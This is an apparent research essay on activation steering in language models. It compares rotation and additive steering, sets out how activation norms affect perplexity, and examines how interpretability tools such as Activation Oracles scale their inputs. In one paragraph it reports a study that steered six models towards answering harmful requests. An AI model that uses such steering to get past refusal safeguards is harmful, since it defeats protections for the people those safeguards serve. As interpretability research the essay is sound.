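Spherical steering did better in every comparison, but the methods differ in more than how they treat the norm. You et al. also use a gate, which rotates an activation only if its alignment with the false direction exceeds a threshold, and rotates it further the stronger that alignment is. Ordinary additive steering has no gate, so it also changes activations that need no correction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same gated rotation and notes that some of its results combine the effects of the rotation's geometry and the gate. Testing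 rotation without the gate would separate these effects, but the paper did not include that test.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the norm's effect. It steers models to respond safely to harmful prompts, using either a rotation or a matched additive update that lets the norm change. The rotation scored higher. However, the additive update is a straight step along the tangent, which turns an activation less than an arc of the same length. For an activation of norm r, an arc of length 0.79r turns it by 45°, while a tangent step of that length turns it by 38°. If the paper matched the two updates by length, the rotation also changed the direction more.

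Vu and Nguyen rotate the output of each normalisation rather than the residual-stream activation h, so their experiments do not test whether steering should preserve the norm of h. The experiments do show that rotation is not clearly stronger than well-tuned addition. When Vu and Nguyen steered six models towards answering harmful requests, the two methods scored identically on one measure of harmfulness in all six models and differed by at most two percentage points on a second. Addition was harder to tune because it needed a separate coefficient for each layer.

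Preserving length did not guarantee fluent text in these experiments either. In Gemma-2-9B-it, rotating within a plane that contains the activation itself raised the average perplexity of the generated text from 2.2 to 8.3, while rotating within a fixed plane left it at 2.2. The fixed plane also gave lower average perplexity in four of the other five models, probably because a rotation in that plane turns only the part of the activation that lies in it. For example, if a vector of length 64 has a part of length 10 in the fixed plane, rotating that part by 180° turns the whole vector by only 18°, whereas the same rotation in a plane that contains the vector reverses it completely.

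### The same angle at different norms

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of the norm by comparing activations that had the same direction but different norms. They steered the seven models from their probing experiments at every token position, at one layer three quarters of the way through each model. The steered concepts were truthfulness, sentiment (on two datasets) and non-toxicity. They computed each steering direction from 256 pairs of contrasting texts and evaluated it on other examples, with one random seed and two data splits.

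For one comparison, they chose a separate α for each token so that additive steering reached the target cosine γ exactly:

α = r · (γ · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

This gives the same direction as spherical steering but a different norm, because addition leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to s unchanged. The norm after addition is r · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²). An activation that starts perpendicular to s becomes 0.5% longer at a target of 0.1, 5% at 0.3, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. Spherical steering keeps the norm at r by shrinking the perpendicular part, which for this activation falls to 71% of its original length at a target of 0.7.

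The two methods performed similarly at low targets, but at high targets the additive version usually had much lower perplexity and was more accurate on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unsteered model's.

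They then started from spherical steering and multiplied the norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, keeping the direction fixed. The table shows the average perplexity ratios and, for two of the norms, the change in task metrics in percentage points. The task metrics measure the intended effect of steering, such as the share of the model's texts that are favourable film reviews.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | Task change, norm × 1.0 | Task change, norm × 1.2 |
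|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity of the four norms in all 70 runs. Task metrics varied by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. The norm therefore affects prediction quality much more than it affects the concept.

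But a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still unusable. If the unsteered perplexity were 10, steering would raise it to 835 instead of 1,518. The models also gained less on the tasks at 0.7 than at 0.3, where perplexity rose by only about 70% and the norm hardly mattered. So for these concepts, the norm has a large effect mostly at strengths there is little reason to use.

Other applications turn activations a long way. At the highest strength Miao and Ungar used, an activation of average norm that started at right angles to s would reach a cosine of 0.6 with s. At this strength, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on TruthfulQA rose from 54.2% to 92.6%. The model only had to state a confidence rating, so the test would not have shown damage to longer text.

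### Why rescaling ordinary additive steering did little

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested additive steering with one α for all tokens, chosen so that the average cosine reached the target. Rescaling the activations to their original norms afterwards barely changed task metrics or perplexity. Another method, which turns every activation by the same angle and preserves its norm, had much higher perplexity at high targets. They conclude that how steering distributes the turn across tokens matters more than whether it preserves the norm.

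Attention sinks could explain both results. Because their activations have such large norms, ordinary additive steering barely turns them. A rotation by a fixed angle turns them as far as any other token's activation, which moves them away from the nearly constant direction that attention heads rely on. Steering every token to a fixed cosine does the same. The norm may matter mainly when steering has disturbed the sinks. Repeating the experiments with the sinks left unsteered would test this.

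### Does a longer activation have more room?

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a larger norm helps because the norm partly determines how much information a token can represent. If an activation must point strongly towards truthfulness at its old norm, too little of that norm may remain to represent the rest of the context. Increasing the norm would leave more for that context.

The architecture rules out the literal version of this idea. Multiplying the norm by 1.2 enlarges every component by the same factor, so at a cosine of 0.7 the truthfulness component accounts for 49% of the squared norm both before and after. The next sublayer receives the same normalised input at either norm. As the earlier derivation showed, the only change is that later updates have less relative effect, as if each were divided by 1.2. The benefit must therefore come from later updates counting for 17% less.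 This is an inference from the design of pre-norm transformers, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not measure it.

Weaker updates could help by protecting the part of the activation orthogonal to s. Spherical steering shrinks this part, but the later layers learned their updates on activations where it has its full length, so they may overwrite too much of it. If so, the best norm is the one that restores this part to its usual length. For an activation that starts orthogonal to s, this means multiplying the norm by 1.005 at a target cosine of 0.1, 1.05 at 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7.

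The measurements roughly agree. At 0.1 the old norm was about as good as any, and at 0.3 the differences above the old norm were tiny. At 0.7 the largest norm tested was clearly the best. The result at 0.5 fits less well, because a factor of 1.2 gave noticeably lower perplexity than 1.1, although the two should have been about equally good. A larger norm may also help by weakening the later sublayers' updates, some of which are probably unsuitable because strong steering gives those sublayers unusual inputs.

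In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's norm and its cosine with the truthfulness direction s fixed, and rotated the rest of the activation by about 11°. This raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average, which confirms that the predictions depend on content outside the truthfulness direction.

A researcher could separate the capacity account from the update account by lengthening each steered activation by 20% and multiplying all later updates at that position by 1.2. Perplexity should stay at its improved level if length itself provides capacity, but return to its value at the old norm if weaker updates are responsible. Algebraically, the second result should hold almost exactly, because the whole residual stream at that position becomes 1.2 times as large and normalisation removes that factor.

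Steering at different depths would be a test with a less predictable result. The benefit of a larger norm should tend to shrink as fewer updates remain and disappear after the last one. If "capacity" means that a larger norm protects an activation's content from later updates, the two accounts are the same.

### How tools that describe activations scale their inputs

Some recent tools pass an activation to a second language model, which describes it in words or answers questions about it. The second model must receive the vector at some length. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a model to answer questions such as whether the text behind an activation is favourable. The prompt contains the number of the layer, one or more placeholder tokens and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes its activation h at each placeholder to

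h + ‖h‖ · x/‖x‖,

where x is the vector to be described. The inserted part always has the same length as h, whatever the norm of x. If the two are at right angles, the result is 1.41 times as long as h and points 45° away from it.

Karvonen and colleagues chose this scaling so that one oracle could accept vectors from different layers, differences between activations, and SAE feature directions without separate calibration. They build on LatentQA, which replaces the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. Replacement can preserve the norm of x if nothing rescales x first, but when they tried direct replacement, activation norms grew excessively during training.

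In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together as a natural-language autoencoder. One receives an activation and writes a short explanation of it, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. The method scales every activation to length 1, multiplies it by a fixed constant and inserts it in place of a token's embedding.

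The training loss is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the activation rescaled to length 1. The original norm is absent from both the input and the target, so an explanation that conveyed it would earn no extra reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but this is variance among the rescaled vectors, so it does not measure how well the explanations capture the norm.

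A reconstruction's length can still differ from 1 if nothing rescales it, but a short reconstruction would suggest a vague explanation rather than a short original. This is because, with a squared loss, the best guess from a vague explanation is the average of all the activations that fit it. If two activations of length 1 fit equally well and are 60° apart, their average has length 0.87.

The missing length becomes a practical problem when researchers use reconstructions for steering. In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a line of verse, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They reconstructed activations from the old and new explanations and took the difference, Δ. The model's activation then became

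h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

They scaled the steering vector to the length of h and chose α separately, because they could not get a suitable scale from the reconstructions. Steering succeeded in about half of the samples. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this formula turns long and short activations by the same angle if they start at the same angle to Δ.

### What these tools cannot report

If two activations differ only in length, both kinds of tool receive identical inputs, so their outputs cannot show which activation was longer or which one the next update would turn further. When an oracle receives activations from several tokens, scaling each vector separately also removes their relative norms. Dividing them all by the layer's average norm would preserve those differences, but attention sinks would then be many times longer than the other activations.

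Losing the norm matters most for differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracle the difference between a base model's and a fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt, and asked it what had changed. The norm of that difference measures how far fine-tuning moved the activation. Differences of norm 0.5 and 50 reach the oracle at the same length, so a tiny and possibly accidental change looks as strong as a large one. Researchers who use such a tool should record the norm of the difference themselves.

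A tool that keeps only the direction of an activation retains much of the information, including truthfulness and sentiment, which probes can read from direction alone. It could also recognise a sink, and estimate the original norm where the direction contains a fixed reference.

A description such as "strongly favourable" needs more care, because a tool that keeps only the direction can report a feature's share of the activation but not how strong the feature is at one token compared with others.

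### Experiments on the inserted length

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the vector inserted into an oracle for Qwen3-8B in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Doubling the length improved the overall score only slightly, but raised the score for avoiding unsupported details from 79% to 85%. They suggest that language models tend to give tokens similar weight, so a longer vector helps the oracle rely on the one token that contains the answer.

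Lengthening the inserted vector changes the activation's direction as well as its norm. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation h and equally long, adding it gives a result 45° away from h and 1.41 times as long. Doubling the vector first makes the result 63° away and 2.24 times as long. Any improvement from doubling could therefore come entirely from the larger turn. Multiplying the combined activation by a constant would test the effect of norm alone.

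Bauer and colleagues also found that every run with the autoencoder's insertion method performed significantly worse than runs with norm-matched addition. They did not formally compare the two methods, which differ in scale, in where they insert the vector, and in whether they replace the activation or add to it. They report that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their own method sensitive to its scaling constant.

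These experiments concern the standard length that all inputs share, so they do not show whether a tool would give better answers if it were given each activation's original norm. This would be easy to test with Activation Oracles, because their prompt already includes the layer number and could include the norm in the same way. Researchers could train one oracle with the correct norms and another with norms shuffled between activations from the same layer, then compare their answers.
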